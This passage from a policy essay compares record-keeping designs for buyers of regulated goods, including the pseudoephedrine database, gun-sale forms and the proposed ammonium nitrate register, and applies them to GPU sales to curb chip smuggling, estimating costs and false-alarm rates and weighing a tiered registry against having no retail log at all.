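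Replacing buyers' names with codes does not take the records outside the GDPR either. In *EDPS v. SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data may stop being personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to reverse the coding. It remains personal data for anyone who can, which here would include the shops and the holders of the key.

The third method is automatic deletion. If the software erases each entry and its backups after a year, nobody can later search or steal them unless an agency has already made a copy. But the shop's payment and warranty records may last much longer, and officials in the United States can subpoena those too. Deletion also rules out tracing an item later. Crime guns often turn up years after their sale, but no one has published how long smuggled GPUs take to turn up, so a legislator who chose a retention period now would largely be guessing.

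All three methods protect people's names better than they protect business secrets. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information as a separate risk, and a GPU log would contain a lot of it. A competitor who learned that a small company had just ordered 400 cards could guess what it was planning, even if the log named none of its employees. The database could store a range such as "100 to 499" instead of the exact number, but it could not then total a buyer's orders accurately.

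## What record-keeping costs, who pays, and why sellers resist

The most detailed official estimate of a purchase log's cost is for the American register of ammonium nitrate buyers, which never started. DHS's *Regulatory Assessment The Ammonium Nitrate Security Program Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2011) put the cost at $300 million to $1,041 million over ten years, with a midpoint of $671 million. These totals use a 7% discount rate, so spending in later years counts for less.

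| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Places selling ammonium nitrate | 2,486 | 6,236 |
| Sales a year | 5.5 million | 29.3 million |
| Staff time per sale | $3.30 | $3.13 |
| Cost over ten years | $300 million | $1,041 million |
| Share spent at the point of sale | 55% | 81% |
| Share spent on storing records | 7% | 5% |
| Share spent by the federal government | 18% | 5% |

DHS assumed that a seller would need five minutes to check the buyer on a government website and write the record, or six minutes if the check was done by telephone. It also allowed each shop $350 for a locking filing cabinet, $250 a year for paper and toner, and 48 hours a year for filing. Its estimate for electronic filing was higher, at 72 hours a year, because it expected staff to type the records into a spreadsheet. It did not estimate the cost of adapting shops' existing sales software, which a large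 chain would probably do.

The number of sales matters far more than any of these details, and DHS acknowledged that it had very little information on sales. After talking to companies and state officials, it assumed 1,000 to 5,000 sales a year at each site. But DHS expected only about 65,000 to 106,000 buyers, which works out to an average of between 84 and 276 purchases per buyer each year. Most of the buyers were farms, and few farmers buy fertilizer every week. Trade between wholesalers and mixers would explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. At ten purchases per buyer, staff time would cost $2 million to $3 million a year, compared with the $18 million to $92 million that DHS calculated. The upper estimate in particular may have been several times too high.

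### Writing the record costs more than keeping it

Buying a gun takes much more paperwork than buying fertilizer, because the buyer has to answer a page of questions about whether the law allows them to own a gun. ATF estimates that Form 4473, the federal form for each sale by a dealer, takes 30 minutes to complete. It has put the total at about 8.6 million hours a year, for roughly 17 million forms.

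Pseudoephedrine sales take far less time each, but there are more of them. The shared database records over 120,000 a day, so each minute a clerk spends logging a sale adds up to about 730,000 hours a year across the country. Barcode scanners and electronic signatures therefore save a lot of time in total, even though they save little on each sale.

Once a shop has made a record, keeping it longer adds little cost. ATF expects its 2026 proposal to let gun dealers destroy old records to save them money, but it gives no dollar figure and describes the benefit as of "unknown magnitude". Large dealers already have systems that could hold the records whether or not the rule changes. Smaller ones may store old files electronically or in a separate warehouse, and most dealers haven't been in business long enough to have records over 20 years old. Savings on storage would therefore be a weak reason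 for legislators to choose a short retention period for GPU records, though they can find good reasons in privacy law.

In its 2025 impact assessment on drug precursors, the European Commission compared three options, from technical adjustments to a full revision with stronger controls. It estimated the savings from simplifying the licences, registrations, trade permits and reports that pass between companies and officials, and weighed them against its own cost of building and maintaining a central computer system. The Commission's stated aim was that "legitimate industry does not bear the cost of criminal actions". Moving the paperwork to a public system shifts some of the cost to taxpayers, though companies would still have to keep their own records.

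### A formula for GPU sales

DHS's method reduces to three terms:

annual cost = sales covered × (minutes per sale ÷ 60) × hourly wage + number of shops × fixed cost per shop + cost of the shared system

For the second year of DHS's low estimate, the first term is 5,486,000 × (5 ÷ 60) × $39.55, or about $18.1 million. Filing, telephone lines and inspections add $3.4 million, or about $1,350 per shop, and the government's systems and checks add $7.3 million. The total is $28.8 million, about three-quarters of the $38.1 million DHS calculated for that year. The rest is mostly the cost to buyers, who would have had to register and then wait at the counter.

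The table applies the formula to two GPU logs, one covering every graphics card sold in the United States and one covering only orders of ten or more. No official estimate exists for either, so most inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how the costs compare.

| | Every card | Orders of ten or more | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales a year | 10,000,000 | 20,000 | Assumption |
| Minutes per sale | 5 | 30 | DHS for the first, assumption for the second |
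| Hourly wage with benefits | $30 | $30 | Assumption (DHS used $32 for garden-center sales staff in 2011) |
| Shops | 5,000 | 1,000 | Assumption |
| Fixed cost per shop | $2,000 | $2,000 | DHS, adjusted for inflation |
| Shared system | $11 million | $11 million | DHS, adjusted for inflation |
| **Staff time** | $25 million | $0.3 million | |
| **Shops' fixed costs** | $10 million | $2 million | |
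| **Total with shared system** | $46 million | $13.3 million | |
| **Total without it** | $35 million | $2.3 million | |

Large orders get 30 minutes because the seller would have to find out whether the business is real and how it plans to use the cards, as European sellers of strong acids do. The column for large orders includes fewer shops because a small shop could avoid the duty by refusing to sell more than nine cards at once.

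Logging every card sold would cost about $4.60 per sale, which is 0.2% of the price of a $1,999 RTX 5090 and 1.5% of the price of a $300 card. Customers' time would add to that. DHS counted only one minute of the buyer's time per sale because it expected most orders to arrive in advance, but a customer at a shop counter waits all five minutes. At $30 an hour, ten million of these waits would cost another $25 million. If clerks could scan a driving licence and finish in one minute, the cost of staff time would fall to $5 million, and the cost of customers' time would fall by the same proportion.

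The log of large orders costs far less in total, but with a shared system it costs $665 per order. Nearly all of that is for the system itself, and a narrow log does little to reduce it. DHS budgeted almost the same amount for its websites, help desk and support staff whether there were 5 million sales or 29 million. Without the shared system, the cost falls to $115 per order, or 0.6% of the price of ten RTX 5090s. The shared system would add $11 million, which is hard to justify because a system limited to large orders would also miss anyone who bought nine cards at each of several shops.

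These results depend heavily on the assumed number of sales. If Americans buy 20 million cards a year, logging every card costs $71 million. The number of large orders matters much less, because even 100,000 would take only $1.5 million of staff time.

### Who pays

In every existing system, the seller pays its own staff to check the buyer and write the record. Different parties pay the other costs.

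| System | Seller pays for | Others pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Cold medicine, US | Clerks' time | Manufacturers fund the shared database |
| Firearms, US | Staff time and storage | The federal government runs traces and background checks |
| Explosives precursors, EU | Checks, staff training and records | Governments run contact points, inspections and any licensing |
| Ammonium nitrate, US (proposed) | Checks, records and time with inspectors | Buyers spend time registering, and DHS runs the website and watch-list checks |

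Sellers and manufacturers can pass on their costs in higher prices, but a small shop has fewer sales over which to spread its fixed costs. On the assumptions above, a shop that sells 100 cards a year would pay $20 per card in fixed costs, while a chain store that sells 5,000 would pay 40 cents. ATF avoids some of this problem by giving wholesalers and manufacturers free software for trace requests.

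Drug makers, unusually, chose to pay for the pseudoephedrine database. This made commercial sense because other states were considering prescription rules like those in Oregon and Mississippi. Mississippi's recorded sales, including prescriptions, fell by about three-quarters when its rule took effect, while the database blocked only about one purchase for every 36 it allowed. A manufacturer could accept losing the blocked sales, and pay for the software too, if that kept the product available without a doctor's visit.

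The manufacturers' trade association also lobbied directly against prescription bills. In Kentucky, it spent several hundred thousand dollars on a campaign in 2012, a very large sum for lobbying in that state. Legislators settled on tighter limits of 7.2 grams in 30 days and 24 grams in a year without a prescription.

Free software made tracking easy for state governments to accept, but the companies selling the medicine were paying for the system that limited its sale. Their association also publicizes the system's results. A government that let Nvidia fund a GPU log would want someone else to evaluate it.

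Chip makers currently have less reason to volunteer. Congress is not close to requiring a licence for each domestic sale of a graphics card, so a log would cost chip makers money without protecting any sales. That could change for data center chips. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and officials would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Chip makers might prefer paying for a record of buyers to facing that requirement.

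### Farm suppliers wanted a rule, but a narrower one

The main trade groups had asked for the ammonium nitrate rule, though it is often remembered as something the industry opposed. CropLife's *DHS Seeks AN Security Comments* reports that the Agricultural Retailers Association and the Fertilizer Institute supported the law because it would make the product more secure and "keep it available" to farmers. Without credible controls on sales, suppliers had to fear that another bombing would lead to a ban.

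After the Oklahoma City bombing, the fertilizer industry also worked with ATF on a voluntary program for reporting thefts and suspicious behavior. Researchers tried to make the fertilizer unable to explode, but failed. In August 2011, Kathy Mathers, the Fertilizer Institute's spokeswoman, said of the proposed regulation, "At this point, it's necessary" (MPR News, *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists*, 2011).

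Three months later, the same institute objected to the paperwork. Loughin (2011) reports in *The Fertilizer Institute Comments on the Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* that the institute told DHS it had undercounted the people who would have to submit information. The institute also thought DHS had misunderstood the technical difference between a "mixture" and a "blend" of ammonium nitrate. Depending on the definition, the rule could have covered a vast number of small sales between greenhouses, nurseries and their customers.

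This objection concerns the most important number in the formula. DHS had probably assumed too many purchases per buyer, while the institute thought DHS had counted too few buyers, and neither had good data on how many sales the rule would cover. More than a decade later, CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a page from the DHS agency that inherited the proposal, still describes it as proposed. A GPU rule could run into the same trouble over whether it covers laptops, complete gaming computers and workstations. If it covers only separate graphics cards, a buyer can avoid it by taking cards out of finished computers, but extending it to everything with a GPU would cover most computer sales.

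### The merchant code for gun shops

Sellers and their customers can fiercely resist a record even when it costs almost nothing to keep. Banks assign each shop that accepts credit cards a four-digit merchant code that describes its line of business. Gun shops used to share codes with sporting-goods stores and other retailers. In September 2022 the International Organization for Standardization, which sets these codes, approved a separate one for gun and ammunition shops after a request from Amalgamated Bank, a New York bank with ties to labor unions.

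Supporters of a separate credit-card merchant code for gun shops hoped that banks would notice unusual spending there and report it, as they already do with signs of money laundering. Some mass shooters had charged thousands of dollars' worth of guns and ammunition to credit cards shortly before their attacks. Gun-rights groups saw the code as a step toward a private registry of gun owners, which would not be covered by the law that forbids the government to create one.

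The code provides less information than either side's arguments suggest. It shows that a customer spent $900 at a gun shop, but not whether the money went on a rifle, a safe or a hunting jacket. A gun purchase at a large general store would not carry the code. The code is therefore a poor substitute for a list of gun owners and a weak warning of suspicious purchases.

Visa, Mastercard and American Express said they would adopt the code, but paused in March 2023 after legislators in several states introduced bills to ban it. The companies cited the confusion that conflicting laws would cause. California, Colorado and New York then passed laws requiring the code, while more than a dozen states, including Florida and Texas, restricted or banned its use.

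Adding a code to a payment system is cheap, so expense can't explain the dispute. The card companies struggled because any nationwide policy would break some state's law or anger a large group of customers. No comparable political movement defends GPU ownership, and few people regard it as a constitutional right. Still, a voluntary national log of GPU sales could fail in the same way if a handful of states forbade it.

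### Chip makers and the word "infeasible"

The chip industry has recently fought over location checks, which the Chip Security Act would require for exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It argued that complex and costly features would damage trust in American chips abroad and hurt exports. It also said its members opposed smuggling and were willing to discuss other approaches.

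Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster gives a quite different account of the company's response. He said in November that its representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions. This is weak evidence on its own, because the remark was not in writing and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about the remark.

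The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes exist on H100s. Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement also relies on software to confirm where chips are.

The claim that the method is infeasible is therefore hard to defend, at least for Nvidia's data center chips. Critics can more easily call it untested, since a prototype on a cooperative owner's machine does not show that the method works against a smuggler who tampers with it. The Action Fund complains that trade associations want proof at global scale before any law, yet oppose the law that would produce that proof. A limited trial on a few thousand exported chips would address both sides' concerns better than more letters would.

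SIA did not mention records of buyers, so its statement is little guide to how chip makers would react to a purchase log. A log needs no new hardware, and a company can't plausibly call it infeasible when pharmacies have kept one for years. But most of SIA's other arguments, about cost and foreign customers' trust, could also apply to a log.

### Four objections and the answers to them

Sellers tend to raise cost, privacy, liability and lost sales together, but an answer to one rarely settles the others.

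Efforts to address sellers' objections have succeeded most on cost. Drug makers took over paying for the shared database, and the US Treasury exempted small checks from bank record-keeping. For GPUs, the formula suggests that a minimum order size would save far more than cheaper storage or a shorter retention period.

Privacy is a harder problem because customers may distrust whoever holds the records, however good the rules are. The ban on a federal gun registry has not reassured many gun owners, because ATF still holds closed dealers' files. With chips, the worry extends to foreign companies. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that compulsory tracking would make American technology look government-controlled. Legislators have tried to address this concern in the bill. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it bars features that weaken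 cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

Sellers worry that customers they wrongly refuse or report will sue them, and that victims will sue if they sell to the wrong person. Congress's 2007 ammonium nitrate law protects sellers who refuse or report a buyer in good faith and on reasonable suspicion. The cold-medicine law likewise protects shops that give their logbook to the police in good faith. A 2005 law shields gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products, unless they knowingly broke the rules on sales. An electronics shop that started its own GPU log would have none of these protections. The log might also increase the shop's risk, since a victim's lawyer could use it to argue that the shop should have noticed a pattern.

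Sellers have less reason to fear losing sales when their competitors face the same rule. If only one shop asks for identification, a customer who dislikes being asked can go next door. A legal duty on every shop removes that disadvantage, except against foreign websites and private sellers. Some companies argue that stricter checks on exported chips would be good for business. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies told congressional leaders that the Chip Security Act would bring faster export approvals and larger deals. Both that claim and the association's warning that exports would suffer are forecasts, and neither side can point to a country that has tried such checks.

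### What electronics retailers think

No American electronics retailer or retail association appears to have taken a public position on recording who buys GPUs, most likely because no bill would require retailers to do it. The Chip Security Act concerns exports, and CSIS describes the draft as excluding consumer hardware, although the export codes in the 2025 version cover the fastest gaming cards.

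The closest evidence of how large store chains would view a GPU log is their lobbying for the INFORM Consumers Act. In force since June 2023, the law requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods worth at least $5,000 in total within a year. The chains supported it because they believed that thieves were selling stolen stock on those sites. Other companies would have to carry out the checks, on people who were not the chains' customers. A GPU log would require the chains to check their own customers, whose repeat business they want.

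## How each design would work for GPU sales

At least one chain has started checking its customers before any law requires it. Around the end of September 2026, Micro Center, which had rationed graphics cards during the shortage, began asking people who bought a computer with an RTX 5090 to sign a form. According to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, staff scan the buyer's driving licence. The buyer gives a telephone number, either declares that the computer is for personal or business use in the United States or names the real user, and promises that it will not leave the country. HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026) reports that a store manager in Tustin, California, told a customer that the hardware can be traced by serial number and that the buyer takes on criminal liability.

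No federal rule appears to require the form, though TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) notes that the form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion. Most of the details come from one customer's Reddit post, so practice may differ between branches. The form may also conflict with California's limits on what shops can record about customers who pay by credit card.

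Micro Center has in effect set up a small purchase log for one product. How useful such a log can be depends partly on its design and partly on what kind of product a GPU is.

### How GPUs compare with the other goods

| | Cold medicine | Guns | Bomb chemicals | Gaming cards | Data center GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | Used up | Decades | Used up | Several years | Several years |
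| Serial number | No | Yes, by law | No | Yes, by makers' choice | Yes, by makers' choice |
| Does a large order suggest misuse? | Usually | Sometimes | Usually, from a private buyer | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Sellers | Pharmacies | Licensed dealers | Hardware shops, farm suppliers, websites | Electronics shops, websites | Makers and distributors |
| Resale | Black market | Easy, often legal | Uncommon | Easy and legal | Through brokers |
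| Main substitutes | Imported methamphetamine | Stolen or homemade guns | Other chemicals | Older cards, rented computing | Rented computing |

A patient can take only so many tablets of cold medicine in a month, so legislators could set a purchase limit that few patients reach. Lawful GPU use has no similar ceiling. Someone who renders films at home can use as many cards as the wiring can power.

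A quantity limit also needs a time period, which is hard to choose for a durable product. The cold-medicine database drops a purchase from its count after 30 days, by which time the patient has presumably taken the tablets. But a GPU bought in January still works in December. Under a limit of ten GPUs in 30 days, a buyer could lawfully collect about 120 in a year.

Like guns, GPUs last a long time, carry serial numbers and are easy to resell. But a GPU falls behind newer models within a few years, while a gun from 1990 is still as dangerous as it was when new. Records of GPU sales would therefore lose their usefulness sooner than records of gun sales.

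The supply of GPUs is much more concentrated than the supply of the other goods. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Secured 94% GPU Market Share In Q4 25* that Nvidia had 94% of the graphics card market in the last quarter of 2025. For data center chips, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory used with them. A government could get every chip's number recorded at the factory by dealing with a handful of companies, while recording retail buyers would involve thousands.

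A customer who can't buy GPUs can rent them over the internet, and no shop will have a record of it. Cold medicine, firearms and explosive chemicals have no real equivalent to this. Since the export rule of November 2026, cloud companies have had their own reasons to check such customers. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reports that Nvidia warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

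### Three test purchases

The designs are easier to compare when applied to the same three orders. All three orders are for the RTX 5090, which usually cost more than $7,000 by October 2026, according to TechSpot.

- A gamer buys one card for a home computer.
- A small animation studio buys eight, for about $56,000.
- A company that the seller has never dealt with orders 200, for about $1.4 million. It is three months old and has a plain website.

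The studio's cards have about as much computing power as two or three H100s. The company's cards have as much as 42 to 85 H100s, depending on the measure, which is well above the lowest threshold in any of the registry proposals. The order looks the same whether the company is a start-up that rents out computing power, an honest reseller or a front for smugglers.

### A stop-sale limit across shops

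This design would copy the cold-medicine database. Before each sale, the shop would send the buyer's licence number and the number of GPUs requested. Suppose the limit is ten GPUs per buyer in any twelve months.

The clerk scans the gamer's licence, and a minute later the gamer leaves with the card. The database records the purchase, although nobody suspected the gamer of anything. The studio can buy its eight cards if it has bought no more than two in the past year. If it bought four in the spring, the new purchase would bring its total to twelve, and the clerk has to refuse the sale even if the staff have known the owners for years.

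The clerk also refuses to sell to the unknown company, but the system takes no further action. Nobody asks what the GPUs were for, and the company can try to buy them another way the same day.

A limit that stopped the unknown company from buying 200 cards would also stop many honest businesses, so legislators would probably exempt registered businesses. The unknown company is registered, so the exemption would let it buy the cards. The limit would then apply only to private customers, who rarely want more than one or two.

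Without the exemption, the company could send 20 recruits to buy ten cards each. Ten cards cost about $70,000, so paying each recruit $1,000 adds less than 2% to the price. But the company would have to trust each recruit with $70,000, whereas brokers of cold medicine risked only a few dollars per box. High prices may therefore discourage split buying of top cards more than a database would, but this doesn't hold for cheaper cards.

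Two customers in the Reddit discussion said Micro Center would not sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. If that is the chain's policy, it amounts to a lifetime limit of one, which suits a durable product better than a monthly limit does. But a customer whose card breaks after the warranty ends would have to buy the next one elsewhere.

Every buyer and every shop shares the work of a stop-sale system. Small businesses that need slightly more than the limit suffer most.

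### Dispersed records searched by serial number

In this design, the shop scans the card's serial number, saves it with the buyer's name and sends nothing to anyone.

Probably nobody will ever read the gamer's entry. But if the gamer sells the card online in 2028 and customs officers find it in a parcel in 2029, an investigator will call the gamer to ask who bought it, and the gamer may not remember. The studio's eight entries work the same way.

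The unknown company receives all 200 cards without delay. If officers later find 30 of them in a shipping container, all 30 serial numbers will lead to one sale. That is much better evidence than 30 cards from 30 buyers, and the shop's file gives investigators a payment to trace. By then the company may have closed, and the other 170 cards may be running abroad.

This design depends on officials finding the GPUs, and they will find far fewer GPUs than guns. American police come across guns in their daily work, but a smuggled GPU that reaches its customer is in a building abroad, where an American official is unlikely to read its label. Most traces would therefore start from shipments that customs officers intercept.

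Smugglers' customers may also rebuild the cards. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that fit gaming cards with more memory or change their shape to suit data centers. If a workshop moves the chip to a new board, the label stays behind. The chip keeps its electronic identifier, but investigators can't currently match it to a retail sale. Card makers could probably solve this at little cost by recording the identifier with the serial number during final testing.

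Scanning a barcode takes a few seconds, so the burden on shops is light. Customers give up little privacy as long as the records stay in the shop and officials ask about one card at a time.

### Suspicion reports with business checks

Under a system like the EU's for bomb chemicals, the shop would record nothing about ordinary customers. It would have to check the business placing any order of ten or more cards, and report any order it could not make sense of.

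The gamer pays and leaves. The studio's owners do the same, because their eight cards are below the threshold. If they wanted twelve, they would have to show the company's registration and explain the project, which might take half an hour.

Few shops keep 200 RTX 5090s in stock, so the unknown company would probably go to a distributor, which has fewer customers and more time for each. The distributor asks who is buying, what the cards are for and where they will run. The last question is useful because 200 cards need far more power than an ordinary office can supply. Nvidia rates each card at 575 watts, so together they draw 115 kilowatts before cooling. A real start-up will have a data center contract, or at least a plan for one, while a careless front company may have only a mailing address. The distributor can refuse the order, or fill it and report it so that investigators can track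 the cards.

A careful front company could rent a room with enough power, just as Breivik rented a farm. A reseller can honestly say that it doesn't know yet who will use the cards. The design also misses small orders that add up to a large one, such as eight cards from each of 25 shops, which makes 200.

Sellers do most of the work under this design, and they take the blame when they misjudge a customer. Honest buyers with new companies will face more questions than others. To place some of the duty higher up the supply chain, IAPS recommended that BIS require the few companies that dominate the market to investigate their customers properly before using exceptions to the export rules.

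### A central registry

A central registry would link each card's serial number to its current owner. The manufacturer would enter the number at the factory, and the buyer and seller would report each later sale.

The gamer has to register the card, then report the sale when a friend buys it three years later. The studio has to do the same for each of its eight cards. The unknown company's 200 cards appear under one name, and an official can ask for a list of everyone who holds more than 100. Of the four designs, only this one could show a stockpile built from many shops and used cards.

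The list would be accurate only if people reported their sales. Suppose Americans buy ten million cards a year, half of those cards change hands once, and people fail to report 30% of the transfers. Each year's cards would then produce 1.5 million wrong entries. An official looking for missing cards would mostly find people who forgot to file a form. A smuggler could spread 200 cards among 20 companies to avoid attention.

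Data center GPUs are much better suited to a registry. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the companies that make and resell the most advanced chips as sophisticated and fully capable of reporting each transfer.

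Aarne and Petrie think governments could start with a census based on chip makers' records, which would cover most data center chips because a few large companies own them. They would set the threshold for registration fairly low, because registering extra chips would cost little and governments would know where the chips were if they later turned out to be more dangerous than expected. The same reasoning works poorly for gaming cards, which have millions of owners without compliance departments.

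### Why a low threshold buries investigators

Any rule that flags buyers by quantity will flag innocent people as well. The share of alarms that are true is:

(H × d) ÷ (H × d + N × f)

The rule flags a share d of the H harmful buyers and a share f of the N innocent buyers.

Sales figures give a rough value for N. Jon Peddie Research (2025) counted 12.0 million graphics cards shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, and I-Connect007 reports the firm's count of 11.5 million for the fourth. The firm's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 11.4 million for the first. The four quarters total about 47 million cards. If Americans buy roughly a fifth of them, they buy about ten million a year.

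The other inputs are assumptions: eight million innocent American buyers, 200 harmful ones, and two hours of an investigator's time per alarm.

| Rule flags anyone who buys in a year | Innocent buyers flagged | Harmful buyers flagged | True alarms | Full-time investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more cards | 400,000 (5%) | 190 (95%) | 1 in 2,106 | 400 |
| 10 or more cards | 20,000 (0.25%) | 120 (60%) | 1 in 168 | 20 |
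| 50 or more cards | 800 (0.01%) | 60 (30%) | 1 in 14 | Fewer than 1 |

With a threshold of two cards, the rule flags nearly every harmful buyer, but investigators would have to check about 2,100 alarms to find each one. After a few hundred false alarms, they would probably stop looking closely. Even with ten times as many harmful buyers, only about one alarm in 210 would be true.

Raising the threshold to 50 cards makes the work manageable but misses 70% of the harmful buyers. Having sellers question buyers works better. Suppose the threshold is ten cards, and sellers ask each flagged buyer to explain the order. If sellers accept the explanations of 95% of innocent buyers and 30% of harmful ones, and report the rest, investigators receive 1,084 reports, 84 of them about harmful buyers, or about one in 13. This takes officials roughly as much work as the 50-card rule, which finds only 60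 harmful buyers, but it also takes about 10,000 hours of sellers' time.

These results assume that harmful buyers don't react to the rule. Once the threshold is public, careful buyers will split their purchases among several names to stay just below it, and the harmful buyers left in the table will mostly be careless. Barnett also notes that developers can spread training over many small sites, which weakens any threshold based on quantity.

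### A tiered design

A government could use a different design for each kind of sale instead of forcing one on all three test purchases:

- Data center GPUs go into a central registry, and makers, distributors and resellers report every transfer.
- Orders of ten or more consumer cards require a business check, and the seller reports any that remain suspicious.
- For all other cards, the shop keeps the serial number with the order number on its own computer.

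American gun law already works roughly like this. The government keeps a central register of machine guns, while dealers report certain multiple purchases and keep the records of other sales themselves.

Under the tiered design, the clerk scans the gamer's GPU but not the gamer's licence. If the GPU turns up in a shipping container, an investigator can use its serial number to find the order, and usually the payment card used. A buyer who paid cash for a cheap GPU would leave no payment card to trace. But two RTX 5090s at $7,000 each exceed the $10,000 threshold at which a seller must identify a cash customer. The studio's order goes through like the gamer's, and the distributor questions the unknown company.

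A company can build a cluster from gaming cards without ever buying a data center GPU, so the rules for the tiers need to be linked. Governments could require anyone whose connected cards exceed the registry's threshold to report all of them, including used ones. A gamer who sells an old card to such a company would not have to file anything.

The registry would cover a small part of the chip trade. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022. They also warn that consumer hardware and AI hardware may become harder to separate. If gaming cards became good enough for the work that regulators care about, more of that work would be done on hardware in the tiers with the weakest records.

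The design deliberately does not check for buyers who split their purchases into orders of fewer than ten cards. Catching them would require a pooled database of small purchases, which would bring back the cost and the many false alarms.

### Arguments against the tiers

A new log can't record the cards that shops have already sold. This matters less for data center GPUs because their stock is growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was less than a year old. If growth continued at a similar rate, a registry of new chips would soon cover most AI computing power, even without a census of existing chips.

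Scher and colleagues (2025) reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which does not shrink when the total grows. They are right if the aim is to stop every dangerous training run. But a registry of new chips would still be useful for export enforcement, which never catches everything.

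For gaming cards, by contrast, Jon Peddie Research expects shipments to fall slightly each year until 2030, when it expects 193 million cards to be in use. Selling that many cards takes about four years at the current rate, so a log would need years to cover most of them. Until then, unrecorded cards would remain easy to buy second-hand.

Foreign shops are a more serious problem for the consumer tiers. If Americans buy a fifth of the world's cards, an American log misses the rest, and a smuggler who supplies China can buy in whichever country checks buyers least. Data center GPUs are easier to track across borders because a few makers ship nearly all of them and can report the first sale wherever it takes place.

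Privacy advocates would add that officials usually find new uses for a useful database. Tax inspectors or divorce lawyers could later use a list meant for smuggling cases. With GPUs, even the original purpose creates pressure to expand the list, because developers need less computing power each year for the same results. If the need falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold of ten cards would have to drop to about three after one year and one after two. The rule would then apply to every gamer, even though no one had decided that gamers were a threat. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". Legislators could guard against this expansion by writing the threshold into the statute, so that only a new vote could lower it.

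The hardest objection to answer is that the consumer tiers would gain very little. Five companies own 71% of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The unknown company's 200 cards would provide less than one part in 170,000 of that total, and a thousand such companies would hold less than 0.6%. Baker and colleagues point out that a small enough fraction of the total could fall within the margin of error of inspectors' methods for verifying an agreement.

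This argument is strong if officials want to know who could train a leading model, since nobody will do that with 200 gaming cards. It is weaker if they want to catch smugglers, because smuggling even a tiny share of the world's chips is illegal. The case for checking bulk orders therefore depends on how many smuggled cards come from American shops, and no one has published a reliable figure. The case for the registry of data center GPUs is stronger, because those GPUs provide most of the computing power.

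### The case for no retail log

Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer cards because old ones will remain available even if governments restrict new sales. Governments would therefore still have to rely on the police and intelligence agencies to stop malicious users. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the benefits of restricting consumer GPUs would probably not justify the administrative cost and the harm to trade.

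Part of their argument depends on enforcement hardware that does not exist yet. They expect this hardware, installed in data centers, to keep powerful models out of malicious hands, so that small owners of chips would have nothing dangerous to run on them. A developer who publishes a powerful model for anyone to download removes that protection. A purchase log would not restore it, because a few cards are often enough to run a model and a quantity threshold would miss a purchase that small.

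Governments can also act on consumer cards before they reach a shop. IAPS estimated that better policy and enforcement could leave a Chinese stockpiling effort with roughly a third as many cards. Its main recommendations include closer scrutiny of distributors and no warranty for cards used in a data center, but none involves shops recording buyers. IAPS also wanted makers to design gaming cards that differ more clearly from data center GPUs. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on general-purpose features or fast networking, so that most consumer chips would resemble those in game consoles, which make it difficult to run other software.

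Gaming cards have lost much of their price appeal for building AI systems. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Matching the H100s' arithmetic speed takes 38 to 76 RTX 5090s, which at $7,000 each cost $266,000 to $532,000. On these figures, the price advantage that IAPS found in consumer cards is now less than twofold and may have disappeared. A company that can lawfully buy or rent data center GPUs has little reason to use gaming cards. A buyer cut off by export controls still has a reason to use them, but logs kept by American shops affect that buyer only if the cards come through one of those shops.

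Aarne and Petrie suggest random checks on distributors. Inspectors could use the invoices that distributors already keep for tax and accounting to see which shops received the cards. They could then look for a shop that sells far more top cards than expected for its size, without learning any gamer's name.

The case for keeping no log is strongest for the gamer and the studio, because records of their purchases would almost never help anyone. It is weaker for the unknown company, because a distributor can easily ask where the 200 cards will run, and many distributors would want to know before shipping $1.4 million of goods to a buyer they don't know.

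If legislators do nothing, shops can still start their own logs. Micro Center already scans some buyers' licences, and no statute written for GPU sales limits how long it may keep the scans or who may read them. People who oppose a retail log on privacy grounds may therefore want a law that restricts the records shops choose to keep.
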